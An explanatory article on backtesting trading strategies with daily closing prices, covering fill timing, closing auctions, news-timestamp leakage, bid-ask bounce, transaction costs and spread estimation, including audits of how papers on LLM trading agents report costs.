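# Backtesting trading strategies on daily closing prices: slippage, market impact and tail risk

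## What a daily-close backtest computes and what it assumes

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading rule would have done on past market data. The researcher takes old prices, applies the rule to them day by day, and adds up the gains and losses it would have made. The simplest widespread version uses one price per stock per day: the closing price, which is the official last price of the trading session. In its usual form every order fills in full at that price, costs nothing and leaves the price where it was. (A fill is the execution of an order, with its own time, price and quantity.)

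Researchers now use the same method to judge AI trading agents, in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), decides what to buy and sell. Some of these agents already handle real money. The US broker Robinhood (2026) reported in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May. An agent can spend only the money in its dedicated account, and the customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood also announced agents inside its own app, which will be open to millions of users, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). At Interactive Brokers, once a client has approved at least ten of the AI's trades over two weeks, the AI may trade a separately funded partition without asking about each order, according to the company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. Charles Schwab,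 by contrast, blocks AI agents that try to log in to client accounts, as Cohen (2026) reported in October in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*.

### From closing prices to a return

The raw material is a table of closing prices, with a row for each day and a column for each stock. Beside it goes a table of weights, the share of the account's capital that the rule wants in each stock after that day's close. Two stocks over three days are enough to show the arithmetic:

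| Day | Close, stock A | Close, stock B | Weight in A | Weight in B | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $100.00 | $50.00 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Tuesday | $102.00 | $49.00 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Wednesday | $100.98 | $49.49 | | | |

A gains 2% and B loses 2% between Monday's close and Tuesday's. The account holds 60% in A and 40% in B, so it earns 0.6 × 2% − 0.4 × 2% = 0.4%. After Tuesday's close, the rule changes the weights to 30% in A and 50% in B. On Wednesday A loses 1% and B gains 1%, so the account earns 0.5 × 1% − 0.3 × 1% = 0.2%.

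The general formula, as Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, give it, is a sum over all the stocks in the portfolio:

R(t+1) = w₁(t) × r₁(t+1) + w₂(t) × r₂(t+1) + … + wₙ(t) × rₙ(t+1)

Here w₁(t) is the weight of stock 1 after the close of day t, and r₁(t+1) is that stock's return from the close of day t to the close of the next day. R(t+1) is the return of the whole account over the same period.

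A one-year test yields about 252 of these returns, one for each trading day, and most studies summarize them with a few figures. Volatility measures how widely the returns scatter, and is their standard deviation multiplied by the square root of 252 to put it on a yearly scale. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what cash would have earned) divided by the volatility. Drawdown is the account's fall from its highest value so far, and studies usually report the largest one.

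Turnover is the value the strategy trades, buys plus sells, as a multiple of its capital. Yao and Zheng compute it by adding up the absolute changes in the weights, which for Tuesday gives 30% + 10% = 40% of capital. This is slightly too low, because a price rise has already moved stock A from 60% to almost 61% of the account, so the strategy actually trades about 41.9%. The error is small here, but the formula also gives zero turnover for a rule that holds the same weights for a year, although the rule has to trade a little every day to keep them.

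### The market behind the price

A closing price is a single number, but a trader buys from an order book, the exchange's list of standing orders to buy and sell a stock, each with its price and quantity. Suppose the highest offer to buy is at $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is at $100.01. The gap of two cents, or 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent), is the spread. Someone who wants shares immediately pays $100.01, a cent more than the midpoint, so an immediate trade costs about half the spread.

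The quantity on offer also affects the price a buyer pays. If sellers have posted only 500 shares at $100.01, an order for 5,000 takes those and then buys the rest at $100.02, $100.03 and higher. This is market impact, which *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024) defines as "the price movement due to one's own trading". A stock's daily volume, the number or value of shares traded, gives a rough idea of how large an order it can absorb.

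None of this appears in the return formula. In its place stand five assumptions, and it is possible to point to where each one sits:

- **The order fills at the close.** The return r(t+1) starts from the close of day t, so the account must already own the stock at that price. An agent that waits for the close before it decides cannot normally trade at it as well.
- **It fills in any quantity.** The weight w(t) is what the rule wants. Nothing checks it against the shares on offer.
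- **It costs nothing.** No term takes away the spread, a commission or a tax.
- **It does not move the price.** The column of closing prices is the same for an account of $10,000 and one of $10 billion.
- **Nothing between two closes matters.** A stock that drops 15% by noon and recovers by the close shows a return of zero, even if the drop would have forced a leveraged account to sell at the bottom.

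Researchers seldom state these assumptions, but *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019) lists sufficient liquidity, zero slippage and zero market impact as conditions for its backtests. Slippage is the difference between the price when the trader decided on an order and the average price at which the order was filled. It consists of delay, the spread and market impact. According to the paper, its assumptions are realistic if the traded volume is high enough. That is fair for market impact if the volume is high relative to the order, but it is too generous for the spread. Heavy trading in a stock tends to narrow the spread without eliminating it, and a strategy that trades every day pays it every day.

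### Why people still use it

Daily closing prices are free or nearly free, and the datasets are small. Ten years of closes for 500 stocks come to about 1.3 million numbers, which a laptop can process in seconds. A full record of the order books for those stocks is vastly larger, and data vendors charge for it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, found that most of the systems it covered rely on readily accessible price and volume bars, and that few make explicit use of order-book data.

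The method is also repeatable. Two people with the same prices and the same weights get the same answer to the last decimal, which is valuable when the answer has to serve as a grading key. *BacktestBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLMs can carry out backtests themselves, needs exactly one right answer per question. Its designers therefore fixed everything: buys fill at the opening price, sells at the closing price, a forced sale clears any position left on the last day, and costs and taxes are zero. For that purpose the choice is sensible. (With an AI agent in the loop only the arithmetic repeats exactly. The agent itself may decide differently on a second run.)

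Convenience does not explain all of it, though, because a more careful daily test needs hardly any more data. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a study of how knowledge of later events leaks into backtests, the agent receives prices up to the previous day's close and its orders fill at the next opening price. Each buy and each sell costs 10 basis points, and no order may exceed 1% of the stock's average daily volume over the past 20 days. This cap would matter only in thinly traded stocks, because the account starts at $100,000 and the cap for a stock that trades $200 million a day would be $2 million.

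The plain version of the backtest introduces little error for some strategies. A small account trading liquid stocks can mostly ignore market impact. According to *Market Impact of Small Orders* (2022), a minimal order probably doesn't move the price, since the book usually holds enough shares at the best price to fill it. Low turnover keeps most of the remaining costs small, because the trader pays the spread and fees only on what he trades. A portfolio that replaces all its holdings once a year trades twice its capital, so each basis point of trading cost lowers its yearly return by 0.02%.

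Small size alone doesn't make trading costs negligible. A $5,000 account pays the same half-spread, in percentage terms, as a $500,000 account, and if its agent trades all day, the costs add up just as fast. The errors from ignoring costs also don't cancel when a researcher only wants to know which of two agents is better. Strategies trade at different rates, as *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out, so costs lower their returns by different amounts.

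### What papers on AI trading agents report

According to the same 2026 paper, many LLM-agent studies fill orders completely at the observed close without discussing the choice, which makes it hard to establish how many do so. Two audits from 2026 reviewed the literature paper by paper and counted what each paper reported.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, chose 18 papers published between 2022 and 2026: 13 trading systems, one benchmark, two market simulators and two framework proposals that report no trading results. They judged each paper on six threats to a backtest's validity: the timing of information, the model's memory of the test period from its training, the choice of stocks, costs, the choice of configuration (along with repeated runs), and the range of market conditions. To pass the cost test, a paper had to quantify commission and at least one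 other friction, and apply both to its reported performance.

That test applied to 14 of the 18 papers. None met it in full, seven met it in part, and seven disclosed nothing on costs. Papers could meet it in part in very different ways. MarketSenseAI, a stock-picking system, deducts five basis points per trade, while ATLAS, another system, states that it leaves out execution frictions.

TradingAgents, in which LLMs play analysts, researchers and traders, is among the seven that disclosed nothing. Xu and colleagues cite a later reproduction on five stocks over one year that reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. They add that readers cannot recompute the ratio or reconcile all the cost components from the published results, so the halving is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

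Xu and colleagues chose papers to cover the main designs, not at random, and refined their criteria as they went. They warn that these counts cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole field. They graded the write-ups without rerunning any system, so the code behind a paper that doesn't mention costs may still deduct them.

Yao and Zheng collected 68 records through a search, removed duplicates and off-topic papers, and set aside 15 as background. They coded the remaining 30 studies, which date from January 2023 to May 2026. One author did the coding and the other checked all 150 entries against a rulebook until they agreed on every one, which is a weaker method than two people coding blind. They could recover some information about trade timing from 26 of the 30 studies, but about costs or turnover from only 14.

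They code all 14 studies as partial reporting in their study-by-study ledger, and none of the studies gives a complete account of its costs. The two audits agree exactly on that point, but Yao and Zheng include a wider range of studies. Several of their 30 use LLMs to search for formulas that predict returns and never simulate an order, so a missing cost model is a less serious failing in those studies.

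The audits are not independent either, since nine papers appear in both. Xu and colleagues applied their cost test to seven of the nine, and for five of those seven both teams found nothing on costs. The teams disagree on the other two, FinAgent and CryptoTrade. For CryptoTrade, Xu and colleagues found a proportional fee, while Yao and Zheng found no treatment of costs. Careful readers can evidently miss a fee or disagree about what counts as one, so a total of 14 could easily be 15 or 16.

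Xia and colleagues give a larger count. They found 80 systems with both tradable decisions and a test of those decisions against a market, and 47 of these report transaction costs. Only one of the 19 systems from their first search, which ended in early March 2026, reports them, compared with 46 of the 61 they added from the following months. Xia and colleagues caution against reading this as improvement in the field within half a year, because they searched several databases the first time and a single preprint server the second, and they coded the later group in one pass without the audit they gave the earlier one. Some improvement is plausible, but these numbers can't show how much. Reporting a cost is also a weaker requirement than the one Xu and colleagues set.

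Even with better reporting, most of the evidence would still come from simulation. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey, notes that agents that execute orders have been tested mostly in backtests, historical replay and dry runs, and little against live liquidity and costs.

### A running example

How much the five assumptions matter depends on how often a strategy trades and how much money it runs. A hypothetical agent places four orders a day, two buys and two sells, each worth 5% of its capital. It trades 20% of its capital a day, or 50.4 times its capital over 252 trading days. If it stays fully invested, it holds twenty positions at a time and keeps each for ten trading days. Each stock it trades has a daily volume of $200 million and a daily volatility of 2%.

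In the frictionless backtest, this agent returns 25% a year with a volatility of 15%. Its Sharpe ratio is 1.67 with a risk-free rate of zero, which Yao and Zheng use, and 1.50 with the rate of 0.01% a day that *BacktestBench* uses. The agent's yearly returns and costs are simple sums of daily ones. Compounding the same daily returns would grow the account by about 27% a year, but simple sums let us subtract costs directly, so a cost of 3% a year reduces the return from 25% to 22%.

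Dividing 25% by 50.4 gives the agent's gross profit per dollar traded, about 50 basis points. The agent makes money only if the costs the backtest leaves out total less than that. Each basis point of trading cost reduces the agent's annual return by about 0.5 percentage points, about 25 times the reduction for the portfolio that replaces its holdings once a year.

So far, the agent could have any amount of capital. With $100,000, each order is worth $5,000, or 0.0025% of the stock's daily volume, a share called participation. With $100 million, each order is worth $5 million and participation is 2.5%. With $1 billion, each order is worth $50 million and participation is 25%. The frictionless backtest gives the same 25% annual return in all three cases.

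## Setting when each order is decided and when it fills

The hypothetical agent's 25% a year assumes that it reads a closing price and buys at that same price. A real order fills after the decision to place it. Whoever writes the backtest chooses when the simulated order fills. The usual choices are the close that produced the signal, the next open, the next close, or an average price over the next day.

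Suppose a rule signals a buy in a stock that closes at $100.00 on Monday. On Tuesday the stock opens at $101.00, trades at $101.60 on average and closes at $102.00, and a week later the rule signals a sale, which fills at $103.00. The trade earns 3.0% if the buy fills at Monday's close, 2.0% at Tuesday's open, 1.4% at Tuesday's average price and 1.0% at Tuesday's close. In any single trade, later fills could just as easily earn more. Over hundreds of trades, the choice of fill time matters only if prices tend to move in the rule's favor soon after the signal. That happens when the rule captures a real effect that moves prices quickly, but also when it uses information from the future.

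### The same close

On the big US exchanges, an auction at 4:00 p.m. New York time sets the official close. During the day, traders send in orders that can fill only in that auction. A market-on-close order can fill at any price, while a limit-on-close order sets the worst price the trader will accept. At 4:00 the exchange counts how many shares buyers want and how many sellers offer at each possible price. The smaller number is how many shares can trade at that price. Nasdaq picks the price at which the most shares can trade, counting the ordinary market orders still open at that moment, and every matched order fills at that one price.

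The deadlines for orders fall before the price exists:

| | Nasdaq | NYSE |
|---|---|---|
| Last market-on-close order | just before 3:55 | 3:50 |
| Last limit-on-close order | 3:58 | 3:50 |
| Last order of a more specialized kind | 4:00 (only offsets an imbalance) | 3:59:50 (D-Orders, from floor brokers) |
| Auction | 4:00 | 4:00 |

The Nasdaq rule for market-on-close orders comes from a notice of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025) gives the NYSE times. The NYSE makes one exception, taking further on-close orders for the smaller side until 4:00 if buy and sell orders are far out of balance.

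A trader can't know the closing price for certain a few minutes early. From 3:50 p.m. Nasdaq publishes how many shares it can pair and how many are left over, and from 3:55 it adds the price at which the auction would currently clear. In Nasdaq's own worked example, that price is $10.25 at 3:55, with 1,000 more shares to buy than to sell. Three sellers respond in the next few minutes, one of them willing to accept $10.00, and the auction clears at $10.00, 2.4% lower. On the NYSE, much of the volume arrives even later. For the exchange's S&P 500 stocks in September 2025, Lichoulas found that D-Orders made up roughly 60% of the volume entered for the auction after 3 p.m., and that floor brokers submitted over 60% of them after 3:57:30, so more than a third of that volume came in the last two and a half minutes.

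A rule that needs the final close as an input can't trade in the auction that sets it. Nasdaq offers a limited alternative, the Extended Trading Close, which lets investors trade at the official closing price until 4:05 p.m., according to Institutional Investor's *Extended Trading Close*, a sponsored article. An order there fills only if someone takes the other side, at a price that may already be out of date. If good news comes out at 4:02, few people will sell at the 4:00 price.

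Filling an order at the same day's close is defensible when the decision comes before the deadline for market-on-close orders. An agent could take a price at 3:45, decide, and send the order by 3:50. The backtest then needs 3:45 prices for the signal and official closes for the fills. Many researchers use the close for both, letting it stand in for the 3:45 price in the signal. This is mostly harmless for a rule that compares today's price with its 200-day average, since the last fifteen minutes rarely change the signal. It is a bigger problem for a rule that buys the day's biggest losers, because a stock can make the list by falling in the closing auction, and the backtest then buys it at that lower price.

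Papers on AI trading agents seldom give enough detail to tell when each order was decided and when it filled. Xu and colleagues checked 14 of the papers they studied for a description of when each kind of input became available and an ordered account of the steps from signal to execution. Each supplied only part of this information.

### The next open, the next close and the day's average

Filling at the next open assumes that the agent decides overnight and submits its orders before trading starts at 9:30 a.m. The agent has more than 17 hours to decide, and the backtest needs only one more column of data, the opening price. Like the closing price, the opening price usually comes from an auction. When a stock has no opening auction, Nasdaq uses the first eligible trade at or after 9:30, which in a thinly traded stock may be a single small order. The next open is a sensible default for an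 agent that reads the day's closes and news in the evening, as long as its orders are small. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) fills at the next open and charges a flat fee plus a tenth of the gap between the close and the open, because a stock that has jumped overnight is harder to buy at its opening price.

Filling orders at the next close is the most cautious of the simple choices, and it needs only the closing prices. The agent has all night and most of the next day to think, and its order reaches the auction well before the deadline. But the test gives up a full day of whatever return the signal predicts. That matters little for a strategy that holds stocks for months, while a strategy that holds them for a day loses almost all the return it was built to capture. Large orders can still be a problem. Nasdaq put the closing auction at almost 10% of its average daily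 volume in 2019. At that share, one of our agent's stocks, which trades $200 million a day, would trade about $20 million in the auction. A $5 million order would then be 2.5% of the day's volume but 25% of the auction's.

An average price over the next day suits large orders, because it assumes that the trader splits each one, called a parent order, into many small orders spread over the session. The usual benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which data vendors sell as a daily figure. Some researchers use the mean of the day's open, high, low and close instead, but this is only a rough estimate. An average price is less realistic for a small account, since traders rarely split a $5,000 order into many pieces.

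### The headline rule

Wang's paper clearly shows how much the timing can matter. Its rule is to buy a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and to sell it short (bet on a fall) after a miss or a cut. Wang ran the rule on 2026 data for 56 large US stocks in two ways.

In one version of the backtest, Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from close to close. A headline published at 4:05 p.m. would be matched to that day's 4:00 close, so the rule would buy at a price set five minutes before the news. This version earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades. In the other version, Wang used each headline only from its publication time and traded from the next open. This version lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

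The difference comes from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on them earned an average of 103.0 basis points when the headlines were matched by date, and lost 8.3 when they were matched by time. The date-matched version made about 14,200 basis points in total (444 trades × 32.0). If each of the 178 headlines led to one trade, those trades made about 18,300 basis points, more than the whole profit, and the other 266 trades lost about 4,100.

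If these stocks move about 2% a day, the average of 458 independent trades has a standard error of roughly 9 basis points, so the 6.7 basis points are indistinguishable from zero and are not evidence that the rule loses money.

The problem isn't limited to one rule. Wang had a language model sort headlines from 2020, 2022 and 2026 into 11 types of event, each good or bad for the stock, which gives 22 combinations. For each, Wang measured the next day's return relative to the S&P 500 and its t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error. A t-statistic of 2 is the customary threshold for a result that chance is unlikely to explain. When headlines were matched by date and returns measured from the close, 5 of the 22 combinations reached it. When headlines were matched by publication time and returns measured from the next open, none did. Bad earnings news seemed to predict a further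 move of 0.79% with the first method and 0.08% with the second. Of the earnings headlines with new facts, 39% came after the close, compared with only 1% of the headlines about analysts' ratings. Matching by date could therefore do little harm to a test built on analysts' ratings but ruin one built on earnings.

The date-matched version uses news too early and fills at a stale price. Wang separated these errors by giving agents running on two language models the evening's headlines before they decided, but still having them buy at the next open. For stocks with such a headline, their decisions earned 0.00% over five days relative to the S&P 500. Measured from the previous close, the same decisions earned 0.53%, though with a t-statistic of only 1.5. Filling at the next open thus removes most of the value of news that leaks by a few hours, but it can't do so for news that leaks by several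 days.

When a timestamp is unclear, Wang errs on the late side. Wang treats a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day, and reads a time without a time zone as New York time, so that news stamped in London time or UTC arrives late rather than early. Wang also tests the finished system by replacing every price and headline after a cut-off day with random ones, replaying the agent's recorded answers, and checking that nothing the agent received up to that day has changed. The agents decide at every fifth close. With cut-offs at fixed points in the period, the check missed a planted calendar-date join in all four of the 2026 runs tested. When the cut-offs were moved to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

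### When the closing price itself is wrong

Even a correctly timed backtest can show profits that were not available, because it was not always possible to trade at the recorded close.

When a Nasdaq stock has no closing auction, its official close is the price of the last regular trade, which happened at either the buyers' bid or the sellers' ask. Suppose a stock's value stays at $20.00 while buyers bid $19.98 and sellers ask $20.02. If the last trade is a sale on Monday, a purchase on Tuesday and a sale on Wednesday, the closes are $19.98, $20.02 and $19.98. This bid-ask bounce makes the stock appear to gain 0.2% and then lose it. A rule that buys after a fall and sells at the next close earns 10 basis points on average in the backtest, because the next close is equally likely to be $19.98 or $20.02. In live trading, it would buy at $20.02, sell at $19.98 and lose 20 basis points.

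Richard Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread in an Efficient Market*, showed that this bounce makes the covariance between successive price changes equal to minus one quarter of the squared spread. He used this relationship to estimate the spread from closing prices alone. In the example, the covariance is −4 square cents, so the formula recovers the spread of 4 cents.

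The bounce also inflates average returns. A stock that goes from $0.95 to $1.05 gains 10.5%, but it loses only 9.5% on the way back. If each close is equally likely to be either price, the average daily return is 0.25%, although the price has no upward trend. A backtest that resets a portfolio to equal weights every day includes this false gain daily. In *Biases in Computed Returns*, Marshall Blume and Robert Stambaugh (1983) found that with buy-and-hold returns, which largely avoid the bias, small companies' stocks outperformed large ones by about half as much as earlier studies had reported. In a large stock with a spread of two basis points, the bias is too small to notice.

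Closing auctions reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Nasdaq's worked example, the best bid at 4:00 was $10.00 and the best ask was $10.15, and the auction closed at the bid.

Closing prices with the same date can come from different times of day. London's stock market closes at 4:30 p.m. local time, usually 11:30 a.m. in New York. Suppose US stocks rise 2% on Monday afternoon, New York time, and London opens 1% higher on Tuesday in response. A table organized by date puts both Monday closes on one row. A rule that buys London shares at the close whenever New York rose that day appears to earn the 1%, but only because it buys four and a half hours before the New York close it relies on. The same error can occur with US data alone on the few days when exchanges close at 1:00 p.m., if the code still assumes 4:00. Daily crypto prices often use midnight UTC as the end of the day, hours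 after the stock closes on the same row.

**Adjusted prices.** When a company splits its shares ten for one, the price might drop from $400 to $40 without any loss to shareholders. Data vendors therefore divide all earlier prices by ten. They adjust for dividends too: if a stock closes at $100 and pays $2 the next day, they reduce every earlier price by 2%. Returns computed from these series are right, but the price levels depend on later splits and dividends. A rule that buys only stocks under $50 would buy the first company years before its split, at an adjusted $40, when the real price was $400. Companies tend to split their shares after a long rise, so the backtest favors stocks that later rose.

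Adjusted prices can also mislead language models. An agent that sees an adjusted price of $40 next to an old headline with a price target of $450 will conclude that the stock is very cheap. In the runs where Wang hides the companies' identities, the code rescales dollar amounts in the headlines along with the prices, so that a price target stays in proportion to the price. A simpler remedy is to use adjusted prices only to calculate returns and show the agent the actual prices from that day.

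### What longer trading hours change

US exchanges now trade overnight. Nasdaq, the NYSE's Arca exchange and others scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). They are open 23 hours a day, five days a week, with a one-hour break at 8 p.m.

The close remains the 4:00 p.m. auction. The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), leaves the opening and closing auctions unchanged. Night trades don't affect the recorded last price. They do count toward a stock's daily volume, according to *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026), a set of answers from UTP SIP, the service that combines trade data for Nasdaq-listed stocks.

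The new overnight session adds another way for code that groups trades or news by calendar date to put them on the wrong row, because a trade at 10 p.m. on Monday belongs to Tuesday's session. Traders could already respond to evening news before the next open, because Nasdaq ran one session until 8 p.m. and another from 4 a.m., as the SEC order describes. Now they can also respond during the night. Overnight trading is still light, at 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026. At that share, a stock that trades $200 million a day would trade about $1.6 million overnight. A backtest that simulates overnight fills needs actual overnight prices and spreads, which a table of daily closes doesn't include.

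### The cost of delay

Delay is the part of slippage that builds up between the decision and the first moment the order can trade. For an AI agent, much of it comes from the time the model takes to run. Suppose a system has seven agents that work in sequence and take 20 seconds each, or 140 seconds per stock. Processing 20 stocks one after another takes about 47 minutes, so a run that starts at 3:45 p.m. ends after the close. Processing them in parallel takes 140 seconds in total, in time for either exchange. Human approval can add more delay. Robinhood's agents require the customer to approve each trade by default, so a proposal made at 4:10 p.m. may wait until the customer checks the phone at ten the next morning. Xu and colleagues list latency among the costs that a study does not account for when it charges only a commission.

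A stock with 2% daily volatility typically moves about 0.7%, up or down, during a 47-minute delay. These moves mostly average out, but the agent consistently misses any part of the move it predicted that happens while it is still deciding.

Wang measured how fast that happens after news, using the ten stocks with the most earnings and guidance headlines in 2026. In the first hour after such a headline, the stock moved 0.40% in the direction of the news, relative to the S&P 500 (t-statistic 2.03). An agent that bought or sold short at that point and held until the next day's close made 0.41% after costs (t-statistic 1.1), and one that waited for the next open made 0.31% (t-statistic 1.0). Wang concludes that a trade an hour late earns nothing measurable. That is right, but both estimates are positive, and 143 events are too few to show whether the true return is zero. Over the last 58 trading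 days, entering within five minutes of the headline earned 0.28% (t-statistic 0.6), so faster trading didn't clearly help either.

### Shifting the fills

One test catches many of these faults at once. Keep the agent's decisions as they are, move every fill one step later, and see how much of the return is left. With a table of closing prices it takes a one-line change, which pairs yesterday's weights with tomorrow's return:

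R(t+1) = w₁(t−1) × r₁(t+1) + … + wₙ(t−1) × rₙ(t+1)

Lagging positions by one day moves every fill from the close used to decide the order to the next close. If orders fill at the next open instead, the old holdings earn the return from the previous close to that open, and the new holdings earn the return from the open to that day's close.

How much should survive depends on when the profit arrives. The hypothetical agent makes about 100 basis points on each position over ten trading days. The table assumes three different sources for that profit, and that a position earns nothing extra after its tenth day:

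| Source of the profit | Same close | Next open | Next close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds evenly, night and day, over ten days | 25% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Half in the first night, the rest evenly | 25% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Errors in the recorded close | 25% | 0% | 0% |

If an agent holds positions for ten days but loses half its backtested return when its fills are delayed overnight, the loss needs explaining. The data may include news dated before it was published, the backtest may have used a price nobody could get, or the effect may be real but fade within hours. Even a real effect would not validate the backtest, because you need intraday prices to tell whether anyone could have traded fast enough.

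For a language-model agent, a test of later fills should first reuse the recorded orders, since a new run may produce different ones. But a live agent whose orders fill later also sees a different portfolio the next day and may decide differently. Where the delay changes later trades, Xu and colleagues also ask for a full rerun.

A return that survives the one-day shift can still be false, because the strategy may use information from further ahead. The shift barely reduces the false return from news dated three days early, or from a split-adjusted price that reveals a rise two years before it happens. A model that learned in training which stocks did well in the test period can still show a profit if it buys them a week late.

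## Charging for the spread, fees and running costs

Once every order has a realistic fill time, the backtest still trades for free. The simplest repair multiplies each day's turnover by a cost per dollar traded and subtracts the result from the return. In the form that Yao and Zheng use:

net R(t+1) = gross R(t+1) − c × turnover(t)

Here c is the cost of buying or selling one dollar's worth of stock. In the two-stock example, Tuesday's trades amounted to 40% of capital. At 5 basis points per dollar traded, they cost 2 basis points of capital, which reduces Wednesday's gain from 0.20% to 0.18%.

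The hypothetical agent trades 50.4 times its capital in a year, so the same 5 basis points cost it 2.5% a year. Its return falls from 25% to 22.5%. With a risk-free rate of zero, its Sharpe ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.50.

Turnover in this formula counts both buys and sells, but many fund reports count only the smaller of the two, which would be 25.2 for this agent. Multiplying that figure by a one-way cost, instead of the cost of a round trip (a purchase and the later sale), underestimates trading costs by half.

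Gross return divided by turnover, about 50 basis points for the agent, is also the break-even cost, the value of c at which the profit disappears. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, asks every paper on LLM trading to report it. Readers can compare it with their own costs without accepting the researcher's choice of c. The break-even cost depends on what the money would otherwise have earned. If an index fund would have earned 10%, the agent's extra return is only 15% and its break-even cost is 30 basis points. Errors in fill timing also affect it. If half the agent's profit arrives in the first night, filling at the next open cuts its return to 12.5% and its break-even cost to 25 basis points.

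| Charge per dollar traded | Cost per year | Net return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bp | 0.5% | 24.5% | 1.63 |
| 5 bp | 2.5% | 22.5% | 1.50 |
| 10 bp | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.33 |
| 20 bp | 10.1% | 14.9% | 0.99 |
| 50 bp | 25.2% | −0.2% | −0.01 |

Most published tests that charge any costs fall somewhere in this table. Zhang had language models classify 91 papers using a rubric fixed in advance, and a script checked that every supporting quotation appeared in the paper. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 51% deduct no costs, 40% charge a flat rate, typically 5 to 20 basis points or a fixed commission, and 9% model the spread, market impact or borrowing costs from data. The papers come from one curated collection, so these shares may not hold for other papers. A flat rate of 20 basis points would cost the agent four times as much as a rate of 5, and few readers could tell which is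 right for a given set of stocks.

### What the spread costs

The spread described so far is the quoted spread. The effective spread is twice the distance between the price a trader actually got and the midpoint at the time of the order. The stock with a bid of $99.99 and an ask of $100.01 has a midpoint of $100.00. A broker may get a small buyer a price of $100.005, for an effective spread of 1 cent and a cost of half a basis point. A buyer of 5,000 shares who needs more than are offered at the ask, and pays $100.03 on average, has an effective spread of 6 cents and a cost of 3 basis points. Part of that cost is market impact, which grows with the size of the order.

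The right charge for a backtest is half the effective spread, which for small accounts depends on the broker. For *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) sent about 85,000 small market orders through six accounts at five US brokers, placing the same order in every account at the same time. The average cost of a round trip before commissions ranged from 0.07% to 0.46%, depending on the account. The wholesalers that fill most retail orders gave different brokers different prices for identical trades, and the payments they make to brokers for orders didn't explain the differences.

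At those rates, the agent's 25.2 round trips a year would cost between 1.8% and 11.6% of its capital, depending on the account. The upper figure is probably too high for stocks that trade $200 million a day, because the experiment also covered less liquid ones. A developer can measure the cost by placing a few dozen small orders with the intended broker and comparing each fill with the midpoint.

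Traders whose orders fill in the opening or closing auction don't pay the spread in the usual sense, because buyers and sellers get the same price. For a $100,000 account that trades large US stocks in the auctions, 5 basis points is a cautious charge. The account would pay more if it used market orders a minute after the open, because spreads are widest at the start of the day.

A flat charge also doesn't account for spreads widening when prices are volatile. Suppose spreads triple on one day in ten, and the agent trades twice as much on those days because there is more news. A charge that is normally 5 basis points then averages 6.8 per dollar traded. A simple correction is to scale the charge with the stock's recent volatility, so that a stock moving 4% a day costs twice as much to trade as it did when it moved 2%. Wang's fee of a tenth of the overnight gap has a similar effect. These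 are rules of thumb, but they put the extra cost on volatile days, which are often when a backtest earns most of its profit.

### Estimating the spread from daily prices

Quotes for past years cost money, so researchers have long tried to infer spreads from the daily prices they already have. Roll's formula needs only closing prices, but it fails for liquid stocks. With a spread of 2 basis points, the bounce between bid and ask creates a covariance of −0.00000001 between successive returns. If the stock moves 2% a day, an estimate from a year of data has an error of about 0.000025, or 2,500 times the covariance itself. The estimated covariance is positive about half the time, and the formula then has no solution. Otherwise it typically gives a spread of around 0.8%, about 40 times the true value.

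Shane Corwin and Paul Schultz (2012), in *A Simple Way to Estimate Bid-Ask Spreads from Daily High and Low Prices*, use the day's range instead. The highest trade of a day is usually a purchase at the ask and the lowest a sale at the bid, so the range contains the spread once, along with the day's volatility. Over two days volatility accumulates, but the two-day range still contains the spread only once. Comparing two one-day ranges with the two-day range therefore separates the two. For small spreads their formula reduces to:

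spread ≈ 2.414 × (√(h₁² + h₂²) − h₁₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the logarithms of each day's high divided by its low, and h₁₂ is the logarithm of the two-day high divided by the two-day low. Suppose a stock trades between $20.00 and $20.40 on Monday and between $20.10 and $20.50 on Tuesday. Then h₁ is 0.0198, h₂ is 0.0197 and h₁₂ is 0.0247. The square root of h₁² + h₂² is 0.0279, and subtracting h₁₂ leaves 0.0032. Multiplying by 2.414 gives a spread of 0.78%, or about 16 cents.

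Now suppose good news overnight moves Tuesday's range to $20.40 to $20.80. The formula then gives a spread of −2.8%. Corwin and Schultz correct for overnight gaps, but many pairs of days still give negative spreads, and researchers often set those to zero before averaging. For a stock with a true spread of 2 basis points, this produces an average of tens of basis points, because negative errors no longer offset the positive ones.

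Later estimators use more of the data. *A Simple Estimation of Bid-Ask Spreads from Daily Close, High, and Low Prices* (Farshid Abdi and Angelo Ranaldo, 2017) compares each close with the midpoint between the high and low on the same day and on the next day. A close at the ask tends to lie above both midpoints and a close at the bid below both, so the product of the two differences is positive on average, and four times that average is the squared spread. *Efficient Estimation of Bid-Ask Spreads from Open, High, Low, and Close Prices* (David Ardia, Emanuele Guidotti and Tim Kroencke, 2024) showed that the popular estimators come out too low when a stock trades rarely, because the recorded high and low then miss part of the true range. The paper's estimator corrects for this and weights the four daily prices to minimize the error.

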